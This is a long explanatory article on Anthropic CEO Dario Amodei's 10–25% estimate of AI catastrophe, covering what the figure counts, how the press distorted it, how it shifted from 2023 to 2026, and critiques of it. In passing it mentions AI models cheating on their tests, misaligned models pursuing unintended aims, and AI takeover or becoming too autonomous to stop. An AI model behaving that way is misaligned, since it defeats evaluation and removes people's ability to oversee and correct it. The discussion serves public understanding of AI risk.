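# Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of AI catastrophe, and the reaction to it

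## What did Amodei say in 2023, and what did the number count?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In October 2023 he said in a podcast interview that the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilization might be between 10 and 25 percent. Since then, campaigners have cited the estimate as an admission, economists have matched it with scenarios of their own, and news outlets have listed it beside the guesses of other executives and scientists. People who repeat the estimate often apply it to different events.

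Amodei was a researcher at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, and later vice president of research at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. After leaving OpenAI, he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and others, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

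People call an estimate like this a p(doom), after the mathematical notation for probability. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and the online circles around them and reached the general press in 2023. Some people use "doom" to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) write that the number typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. They distinguish this from p(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction once "transformative AI" has arrived, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people do.

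A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The XPT, a forecasting tournament that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills 10% of the human population, and its forecasters estimated extinction separately. With eight billion people alive, that threshold is 800 million deaths, leaving more than seven billion survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates how bad a disaster is at the time from whether humanity can recover from it. It allows that people could lose any meaningful say over their future through slow institutional change, without a catastrophe.

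### The interview

The number comes from episode 82 of The Logan Bartlett Show, *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, released on 6 October 2023. The host, Logan Bartlett, invests in software companies for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, and much of the 109-minute conversation is about Anthropic's history, its business and the AI industry's next few years. A segment titled "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts at 1:38:03 and lasts less than three minutes. The show notes also list a 35-second segment called "Will AI destroy humanity?" almost forty minutes earlier.

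Amodei told Bartlett that there might be a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization as a whole. His words are known mostly through quotations in press reports from that October and in later papers, which give his sentence in nearly the same form. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes a longer transcription in a footnote. There Amodei begins with "I think I've often said", and he had already spoken of "10% or 20%" in July 2023.

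He also explained what he was adding up. The fullest press quotation, in IBTimes UK, has him counting "something going wrong with the model itself" alongside "people or organisations or nation states misusing the model" and the model "inducing conflict among them". Those are three quite different routes to disaster:

- A failure of the model is, at civilizational scale, mainly misalignment: an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.
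- In misuse the model does what its user asks, and the user wants to do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon.
- Induced conflict needs neither a rogue model nor a malicious user. Two states might go to war because one fears that the other's AI will soon give it an unbeatable lead.

Amadori and colleagues label the figure as including "intentional misuse", so interpreting 10–25% as the chance that AI turns on humanity overstates what Amodei said.

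He also gave a 75–90% chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". If the world avoids the downsides, he said, curing cancer, lengthening human life and solving mental illness may all be within reach. The 75–90% and the 10–25% for catastrophe add up to 100%, so a world in which AI puts a large part of the workforce out of a job while civilization carries on has to count as "fine", and a world in which nobody builds powerful AI is left out. Taken literally, the estimate is therefore conditional on the technology arriving, which makes it closer to Growiec and Prettner's p(doom|TAI) than to a plain p(doom). Amodei was probably speaking more loosely, and by "fine" may have meant only that no civilizational catastrophe occurs.

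### What the total leaves out

Amodei attached no numbers to the three routes. Some invented ones show how such an estimate works. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% from misalignment, 8% from misuse and 5% from conflict, and suppose the three risks are independent. Civilization comes through only if it escapes all of them, and the chance of that is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.80. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

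1 − 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

The chance that at least one of these things goes wrong is 20%, within Amodei's range. Adding the separate chances gives 21%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two things go wrong.

The three risks are probably not independent, although assuming they are simplifies the calculation. For example, a government frightened of losing an AI race is more likely both to misuse a model and to start a war over one. The total therefore depends on how much the risks overlap as well as on how large each one is. It would be 8% if the smaller risks struck only in worlds where the largest did too, and 21% if no two ever coincided.

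Working backwards from the total is even harder. In the table below, the chance of catastrophe stays almost fixed while the share from each of the three routes changes. The last column is based on the further assumption that half of all misalignment catastrophes kill everyone, compared with one in twenty misuse catastrophes and one in fifty conflicts. These fractions are invented, like the other figures in the table.

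| Invented case | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict | Any catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 8% | 8% | 5% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| Mostly misalignment | 17% | 2% | 1% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Mostly conflict | 1% | 2% | 17% | 19.5% | 0.9% |

A listener who hears only "about 20%" cannot tell these cases apart, although extinction is nine times as likely in one as in another. The remedies also differ, because technical work on alignment would remove most of the danger in the second case but hardly any in the third, where diplomacy would help far more.

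Growiec and Prettner set Amodei's 10–25% in a table beside component probabilities that they chose themselves. His range is compatible with their scenarios, but that doesn't show how he arrived at it. Their analysis covers AI takeover and, as they acknowledge, leaves out deliberate misuse, which Amodei included in his estimate.

Amodei's estimate certainly includes extinction. In 2017 he said he saw no reason in principle why an advanced AI couldn't destroy humanity, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations by the campaign group ControlAI. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. But he didn't give a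 separate probability for extinction in the October figure, so someone could accept the whole 10–25% and still think extinction very unlikely.

He set no time limit either. A 20% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.2% a year. Spread over the 77 years from 2023 to the end of the century, it is about 0.3% a year. Amodei's statement is consistent with both rates, though a government would reasonably treat them as different problems.

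*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what a catastrophe probability needs before anyone can assess it: a defined event, the context in which people deploy the AI, a time period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. Amodei supplied a loosely described event and no method. His range is the span within which his own guess seems to vary, not a statistical interval. But he was answering a question near the end of a long podcast, and his wording, "might be," suggests he was guessing.

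### How the press reported it

The earliest of the October reports, published by the technology newsletter Newcomer on 17 October, quoted Amodei's sentence correctly while promoting a podcast episode about doomsday scenarios. The title, *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, went further than Amodei had, but the report added that even on his estimate the most likely future is a more boring one.

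Five days later, *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI* (Armitage, 2023), in The Sunday Times, kept the full range and the words "catastrophically wrong", but applied them to "an AI system". That omits the scale of the event and suggests that the estimate was only about malfunctioning machines. The same sentence misidentifies Amodei as chief executive of Google.

By the last week of October, some headlines gave only the top of Amodei's range. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), from an American conservative media-criticism site, gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans" in its headline, and its second sentence has Amodei warning of a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". The next paragraph quotes him in slightly garbled form but includes the 10 percent. *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*, from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, tied the story to Google's new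 investment in Anthropic, and its headline adds that the company's chief executive "admits AI has a one in four chance of destroying humanity". The article, which credits the Daily Mail, restores the full range but still wrongly applies it to the destruction of humanity, before quoting Amodei accurately further down. IBTimes UK put "destroying the world" in quotation marks, although Amodei did not use that phrase in the sentence where he gave his 10–25% estimate.

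These reports quoted the top of Amodei's range and changed the event from catastrophe to human extinction. Quoting the top is fair enough if the reader can see that it is the top, as in IBTimes UK's "as high as 25 per cent", but "one in four" hides the fact that Amodei thought the risk might be one in ten. Changing the event matters more. A one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity follows from his words only if the highest figure is right and every catastrophe leaves no survivors, and he said neither. A disaster "on the scale of human civilization" may be close enough to the destruction of civilization for a headline, but it is still far from the extinction of the species, as the tournament's threshold of 10% of the population shows.

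The reports also made the remark seem more recent than it was. The Blaze dated it to "earlier this week" and IBTimes UK to "last week", though the interview was more than two weeks old. By the time these reports ran, Google was investing in Anthropic, and the British government was about to hold its first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. ControlAI used the occasion of the summit to object, in IBTimes UK, that firms with such fears were shaping the rules.

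More careful writers quoted Amodei correctly but in a misleading context. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a ControlAI paper from the same month, accurately describe the estimate as the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe", but under the heading "Extinction risks from advanced AI". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduced his exact wording to show that company leaders fear catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is only one of the three things his estimate covered. Writers also kept dropping the lower end of the range. That September, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) gave his earlier figure as 25%.

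## How has the figure changed between 2023 and 2026?

Amodei's estimate has hardly changed, though the event he was describing has changed more. On four public occasions from July 2023 to June 2026, he either gave odds between 10 and 25 percent or let an interviewer attribute them to him. His answers are consistent with a steady belief that the risk was about one in five.

| Date | Occasion | Odds | Event |
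|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" |
| 6 October 2023 (release) | The Logan Bartlett Show | 10–25% | something going "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization |
| 17 September 2025 | Axios AI+ DC Summit | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |
| 10 June 2026 (release) | Bloomberg's The Circuit | 10–25%, in the interviewer's question | "civilizational collapse", in the interviewer's words |

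### July and October 2023

At Fortune's technology conference in Deer Valley, Utah, Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risks from AI. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports that Amodei sorted his worries by how soon they would arrive. He said bias and misinformation were already here. In a couple of years, models better at science and engineering might let people do "very bad things" that they couldn't before. Later, models that act in the world instead of only producing text might become too autonomous to stop, with existential risk at the extreme end. He advised against freaking out about existential risk, since it wasn't going to arrive tomorrow.

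Kahn then asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". "This" might mean AI as a whole, or the existential risk Kahn had first asked about. It can hardly include bias and misinformation, because Amodei had just described those as present problems. It is unclear whether it would include, for example, an engineered virus that killed a hundred thousand people.

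Three months later, in October, the top of his range was 25% instead of 20%. He probably hadn't become more alarmed. He introduced the range as something he had often said, so he seems to have thought he was repeating himself. "10% or 20%" was also too rough an estimate for five points to matter. The October answer was more informative because he explained what he was counting (model failures, misuse and conflict) and how large the disaster had to be.

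### The answer to Axios in September 2025

Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) while interviewing him and his co-founder Jack Clark at the Axios AI summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. "I really hate that term," he replied, according to Axios. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

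Axios told its readers that p(doom) means the probability that AI destroys humanity. In an X post about the same exchange, which appears in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, Axios said the question was about the chance that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei objected to the term p(doom) and then used his own description. His 25% is therefore not an estimate of extinction, even though the article gives the reporter's definition shortly after the figure.

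As in 2023, the two chances add up to 100%. But the alternative to catastrophe has changed from "everything goes fine", which can include many mediocre futures, to "really, really well", which excludes them. Yet Amodei takes at least one mixed future seriously. In *Inside Anthropic*, a Bloomberg documentary from June 2026, he describes a possible economy with very fast growth alongside high unemployment or many low-wage jobs, and high inequality. On the Axios scale, that future has to count as either a disaster or a triumph. He may have meant only that AI will push the world towards one extreme or the other, without trying to assign every possible future to a side.

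The discussion of jobs is the main reason to suspect that the 2025 estimate covers more outcomes than the 2023 one. The interview covered work, security and models that cheat on their tests, and a listener could reasonably take "really, really badly" to refer to all of it. Windows Central reports that Amodei warned of white-collar jobs disappearing within one to five years, perhaps with double-digit unemployment. He expected the government would have to support people through the transition, and proposed taxing AI companies. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that he wasn't certain the job losses would come, but thought them "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic had to warn people.

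Suppose that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 15%, and that in 2025 he still did, but now also counted a disaster for employment, to which he gave 12%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 0.25

These components are invented, but they show how his answer could rise from 15% to 25% with no change in his view of catastrophe. His estimate of catastrophe could even have fallen, since a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 17% chance of an employment disaster also give about 25%. So the sequence "10% or 20%", 10–25% and 25% isn't evidence of a rising trend, although it doesn't show that his views stayed the same either. If he meant the same event as in 2023, he had moved to the top of his old range, perhaps because he was more worried or just because he was asked for a single number on stage.

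News coverage made the event harder still to pin down. Windows Central applied the 25% to job losses and security risks in its headline, but later in the article described it as the chance of "AI dooming us all". The writer then gave the remaining 75% as the chance that AI doesn't doom everyone, a much lower bar than things going "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster" and compared the risk to a car that has a one-in-four chance of exploding every time the driver turns the key. That comparison greatly overstates the risk, because the driver would face it again at every start and have about a 6% chance of surviving ten. Amodei's 25% applies once, to how AI turns out overall, however many models companies release.

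### "Doomerism" and likelihood in the January 2026 essay

Four months after the summit, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a long essay on the risks of AI. Near the start, he asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed. This may be why he dislikes the term p(doom), which reached the general public in those years.

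Amodei's 10–25% estimate also dates from 2023, but it doesn't conflict with what he wrote later. It leaves a 75–90% chance that everything goes fine, so he didn't consider doom inevitable. He later objected to a style of argument, and a 25% estimate can be sober or hysterical depending on what supports it.

Amodei also asks readers to acknowledge uncertainty, and writes that nothing in the essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He says AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines, some or all of the dangers he discusses may never materialize, and others he hasn't considered may appear. His descriptions of particular dangers therefore shouldn't be read as an updated estimate. He didn't withdraw the old estimate either, since he can decline to rate each danger and still have a view about the total risk.

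He doesn't stick to the disclaimer strictly. In the same opening pages, he sees a "strong chance" that powerful AI could arrive very soon and a "decent chance" that governments and companies will eventually need to take much more significant action. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. His civilizational concerns are about AI at this level, a more specific threshold than any he attached to the odds in 2023.

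The essay contains one direct comparison over time. Amodei writes that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A danger can get closer without becoming more likely overall. A patient a week away from a risky operation is closer to danger than one three years away, though both may have the same chance of dying in surgery. The risk per year does rise, because the same total risk is spread over less time. Amodei could therefore have grown much more worried about the near future without changing his 10–25% estimate.

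### What he accepted on The Circuit

Bloomberg released its documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) on 10 June 2026 as an episode of its interview series The Circuit. In the film's transcript, the interviewer, Emily Chang, tells Amodei that he has given "roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse" and asks whether something Anthropic built might be the cause. People who summarized the film online attributed the figure to Amodei, but in the film Chang is the one who states it.

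"I certainly hope not," he answers. He attributes "that probability" to the technology itself, to there being many countries, and to an economy of many companies, where new ones appear if anyone leaves a gap. He adds that an airline could be ten times safer than its rivals and still be unable to guarantee that its planes never crash. Chang replies that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei agrees that "25% is too high." He means that a 25% risk is unacceptable, and goes on to say that Anthropic is trying to make the probability much lower. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for a downward revision of his estimate.

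He had two chances to dispute the number and did not, so it is fair to conclude that he still accepted something like the old range. This is weaker evidence than an estimate he volunteered, particularly about which event he thought the number described. "Civilizational collapse" is Chang's phrase, and it is narrower than the one Amodei used in 2023. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, but civilization could survive it. Amodei's explanation also emphasizes competition between countries and companies, whereas in 2023 he listed model failures alongside misuse and conflict. That difference may only reflect the question, which was about Anthropic's responsibility.

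A week later Bloomberg released a longer cut of the conversation, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The interview-transcript website CEOInterviews.AI states in its summary that he "reaffirmed" the 10–25% estimate, but that word is too strong for the exchange in the documentary. Elsewhere in the longer cut, he calls the danger "a bigger and bigger risk" but also describes himself as "increasingly optimistic" that humanity will get through. Those views are compatible, because more capable models could raise the stakes while better safety work improves the odds, but they don't show whether his estimate went up or down.

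Amodei's remarks about jobs in the longer interview may also show how he uses numbers. Discussing his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he complained that people cut his remarks down to three seconds. He said he had always meant "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". If he treats the odds of catastrophe the same way, the difference between 20% and 25% is not meaningful.

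No newer figure from Amodei is known for July to December 2026. He spoke about the risks in that period, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "We need to slow down", but a percentage can't be inferred from that remark.

### How the range and the single number got mixed up

By autumn 2026, both 25% and 10–25% were being cited as Amodei's current estimate, and Axios published both on 9 September. That week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a widely read post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. An Axios explainer on how AI might kill everyone gave Amodei's estimate as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) instead used the 25%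 from Axios' own summit, and cited it alongside computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction to show that influential people had long shared Hubinger's position.

They may well share his worry, but the estimates aren't interchangeable. Unlike Amodei's 25%, Hubinger's estimate is for a specific event by a specific deadline. Since extinction is a catastrophe, anyone who agrees with Hubinger must also put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. But agreeing with Amodei doesn't require agreeing with Hubinger, because Amodei's estimate sets no minimum for extinction.

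At least one widely read online list of p(doom) estimates combines the two versions in a single entry. It dates Amodei's 10–25% estimate, which is from 2023, to 17 September 2025 and cites the Axios report from that day, in which the only figure from him is 25%.

Coverage of the Circuit documentary added further confusion. *Dario Amodei's full picture*, an article in the newsletter The AI Corner, has "a 25% chance of collapse" in a heading and "10 to 25 percent" in the text below. It also combines Chang's sentence about the airplane and Amodei's reply into one quotation, so Amodei seems to raise the comparison himself. Amodei said that half of what Anthropic does is aimed at reducing the risk, but the article changes this to half of the company's operating budget. One repost of the film is dated 11 November 2024, although the conversation covers events from 2026. Anyone who trusted that date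 would add a 2024 estimate to the timeline, even though the exchange took place in 2026 and Chang supplied the number.

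## Is the estimate honest disclosure, marketing or false precision?

Amodei says he talks about the risks because people building AI should tell the public what they believe. Some critics think he exaggerates the danger to help Anthropic. Others accept that he is worried, but think he shouldn't put a number on the risk, or that he understates it. His motives don't determine whether the estimate is accurate.

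### The duty to warn

In July 2025, Amodei told Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, that Anthropic has a duty to warn the world about what may be coming, even though nobody can be sure. He said he feels this way because he values AI's benefits so highly. His father died of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within a few years of his death, and Amodei gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow everything down.

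The best argument for disclosure is that AI companies know things outsiders don't. Their staff use models months before release and see how those models behave in tests. If the companies privately thought the chance of catastrophe was one in five and kept quiet, voters and legislators would make decisions without information they would want.

Amodei defended his openness again after the investor Gavin Baker accused him of turning the public against AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes his long reply, posted on X on 15 August 2026. Amodei denied that he had been too negative, pointing to essays in which he covers benefits as well as risks, and complained that short clips make him sound gloomier than he is. He agreed that the public dislikes AI, but blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that long predated his warnings. He wrote that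 actually curing cancer would win people over, but an advertisement promising that AI will do so would look like one more deception. Until AI companies have results like that, he would rather be honest about the risks.

Amodei is probably right that the distrust is older than his warnings, though headlines about a one-in-four chance of destroying humanity probably made it worse. But even if he had caused all of the gloom, that wouldn't make the estimate dishonest, because people ought to be worried if the risk really is about one in five.

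A bigger weakness of the disclosure argument is that Amodei gave no method for his estimate, so listeners learn what he believes but can't check it.

### Fear as a business strategy

In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to AI companies describing terrible harms from their own products while acting helpless to prevent them. He calls this "doom trolling" and compares it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about it. Newport argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work immediately and lobby for others to stop, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. On this argument, Amodei's estimate is dishonest only if he doesn't believe it.

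Newport suggests that a company might gain from insincere warnings because they make its technology seem more powerful just before it sells shares, and because they appeal to engineers who already think this way. In *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann similarly argues that Amodei had an enormous financial interest in presenting himself as the solution to the dangers he described in his January 2026 essay. Anthropic was then raising billions of dollars at a valuation of $350 billion.

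But Newport, who coined "doom trolling", seems to think that the companies largely mean what they say. In an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he went through the possible motives and concluded that Silicon Valley's culture explains more than calculation does, because people there have come to regard talk of machines replacing humanity as normal. He took the public's fear as a sign that the companies weren't playing "some grand game of 4D chess". In a later blog post about an incident at OpenAI, he wrote that the more he talks to sources connected to these companies, the more he believes that futurist ideas really drive them.

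A reader commenting on *Dear AI Companies*, Newport's blog post about the op-ed, brought up the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide them. Newport wants AI companies to talk like ordinary consumer businesses and assure customers that they do not intend to cause existential damage. An executive who believed in a 10–25% risk could truthfully say this, since nobody at Anthropic intends a catastrophe, but it would leave out the risk itself, which is what customers most need to know about.

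Other critics accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour Anthropic over its rivals. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. When Kantrowitz put this to him in July 2025, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable. It also shares its research on how models work internally even when that research has commercial value, which a company trying to keep the field to itself would be unlikely to do.

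Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture against open-source AI, in a statement to Lichtenberg (2025) for *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Nvidia has its own interest in the dispute, because Amodei wants the United States to restrict exports of the chips Nvidia sells.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar, made the most specific version of the charge. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily comply with, which would drive out startups and open-source models. Amodei replied in the August post that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget,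 or apply only to the most advanced models.

The exemptions matter because much of the cost of complying is the same for a large company as for a small one. If a testing regime cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at a reported $65 billion a year in August 2026. A startup with $100 million in revenue would pay 20%, which might well put it out of business. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup would pay nothing, and a company just over the threshold would pay the largest share, about 4%. Rules like these would protect small startups, as Amodei says, but could still favour Anthropic over medium-sized rivals. Anyone can check a proposal for this kind of advantage without knowing whether Amodei is really afraid.

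### Evidence about his motives

One test of Amodei's sincerity is whether his warnings have hurt him or Anthropic. On the podcast, he said officials and executives of far larger companies attack him whenever he speaks up. He described Anthropic as a $60 billion company facing perhaps $20 trillion of capital invested in making AI go faster. In June 2026, the warnings may have directly hurt Anthropic's business. The company had said in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. When it released a version with guardrails two months later, the Trump administration put its new models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to disable access temporarily. Newport thinks the administration was partly calling Anthropic's bluff.

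But these losses came from policy positions and warnings about particular models, and it is hard to find any that came from the 10–25% estimate. The warnings haven't ruined the company, which investors valued at $965 billion by May 2026. That valuation doesn't show that fear attracted customers, who may simply have wanted a model that writes good code.

Amodei was saying in 2017 that advanced AI could destroy humanity, four years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the worry to promote the company. But Newport notes that executives including Amodei softened their job-loss predictions in spring 2026, around the time that Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public. This is the best evidence that commercial considerations affect what Amodei says, but it concerns jobs, and he let the 10–25% estimate stand in the Bloomberg documentary that June.

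In the July 2025 interview, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at "maybe 20 or 25%", and said that all his warnings would look silly if that happened. Someone trying only to make his technology sound powerful would have little reason to volunteer this.

Anthropic also had to describe its business risks to investors. On 26 October 2026, it published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

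Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which discourages hype. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, however remote. A warning that something "could" happen is consistent with a 25% risk and with one in a million, so Anthropic's filing is only weak support for Amodei's number. Anthropic also uses the danger to attract investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which the founders say they started the company "in large part" to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

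People who suspect the estimate is marketing can fit almost any statement into that theory. After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his own extinction estimate in September 2026, Axios reported that people widely took it as either a disastrous communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. If statements that embarrass the company and statements that help it both count as marketing, nothing an employee says could count against the theory. Better evidence of marketing would be internal documents in which Amodei gave much lower odds than he gives in public, or a pattern of his estimates rising before funding rounds and falling when regulators took them seriously. His few public estimates show no such pattern.

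Amodei most likely believes roughly what he says, and Anthropic probably gains something from his saying it. Similarly, a vaccine maker that warns of an epidemic has an interest in being believed and may also be right. Amodei argued in August that honesty is right in itself and possibly better for public trust as well.

### Putting a number on a guess

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) tells people who want to reduce the risk from AI that the term harms their cause. One reason is that people use it for different events. One commenter imagined two people who both think AI will very probably take power from humanity but leave people alive. One gives a p(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, because only the first counts losing power as doom. King adds that most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. For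 a general audience, he recommends plain phrases such as "It's risky."

*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), by the infrastructure engineer Jake Gold, is a response to Hubinger, but most of its argument applies equally to Amodei. Gold objects that the public assumes a percentage from a senior person at an AI company is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to draw on, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants experts to explain publicly how things could go wrong without making up a number.

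Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, made a related complaint about Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post Hubinger had supported. In passages quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Cantrill writes that Coxon is not an expert on infrastructure or bioweapons, "nor, for that matter, on extinction", and that experts abuse the public's trust when they raise alarms beyond their own field. This criticism applies less to Amodei because he worked in biology before AI, but his estimate also covers wars between states, on which he has no special expertise.

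The main problem with the estimate is that nobody can tell how good a guess it is. "False precision" doesn't quite describe that problem, because a hedged range of 10–25% is hardly precise.

The case for giving a number anyway is that words are more ambiguous. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If Amodei had called catastrophe "a serious possibility", listeners could have taken him to mean 1% or 50%.

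The size of the risk also affects what is worth doing about it. A safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk would prevent a catastrophe in 2 of every 100 possible futures if the risk is 20%, but in only 1 of every 10,000 if it is 0.1%. A very expensive measure might be worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.1%, so even a rough estimate is useful if it is approximately right.

Commenters on King's post argued about whether a guess that might be off by a factor of ten is informative. For probabilities, it makes sense to apply the factor to the odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and dividing those by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1%. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying those by ten gives 10 to 3, or about 77%. So if Amodei's range could be off by a factor of ten either way, the risk is somewhere between about 1% and 77%. Even 1% would be an intolerable risk for most technologies.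 Gold could fairly reply that the error could be more than tenfold.

Events won't settle the matter quickly either. If civilization avoids catastrophe, someone who put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and someone who put it at 20% will have given it 80%. That favors the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.24 (0.99/0.80), which is very little evidence. Amodei's forecast that models might stop improving by mid-2027 is easier to score, and a long record of such forecasts would show how far to trust his odds.

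He also rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. He brought up the complaint that anyone who sees a 5 or 10% risk is just rolling the dice, and answered that AI development is "a multi-step game". Companies build a somewhat more powerful model, test it more intensively and respond to what they find, so the odds depend partly on what people do next.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, found a better way to give such numbers. In "My views on 'doom'", from April 2023, Christiano gives separate odds for separate events: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future in that period. These events overlap, with takeover accounting for 11 of the 20 points for mass death, so most people survive in half of the takeovers Christiano imagines. A journalist could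 accurately quote Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, but a reader of the post would know what each figure meant. Christiano also warns that the numbers are very rough and change from day to day. Splitting up the estimate answers most of King's objection, but Gold's still applies because the estimate is no better supported.

### Whether he is too mild

Some critics think Amodei isn't alarming enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's January 2026 essay uses the word "autonomy" when Amodei should write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". Mowshowitz calls this lack of bluntness a major weakness because it gives people who don't want to listen an easy excuse not to.

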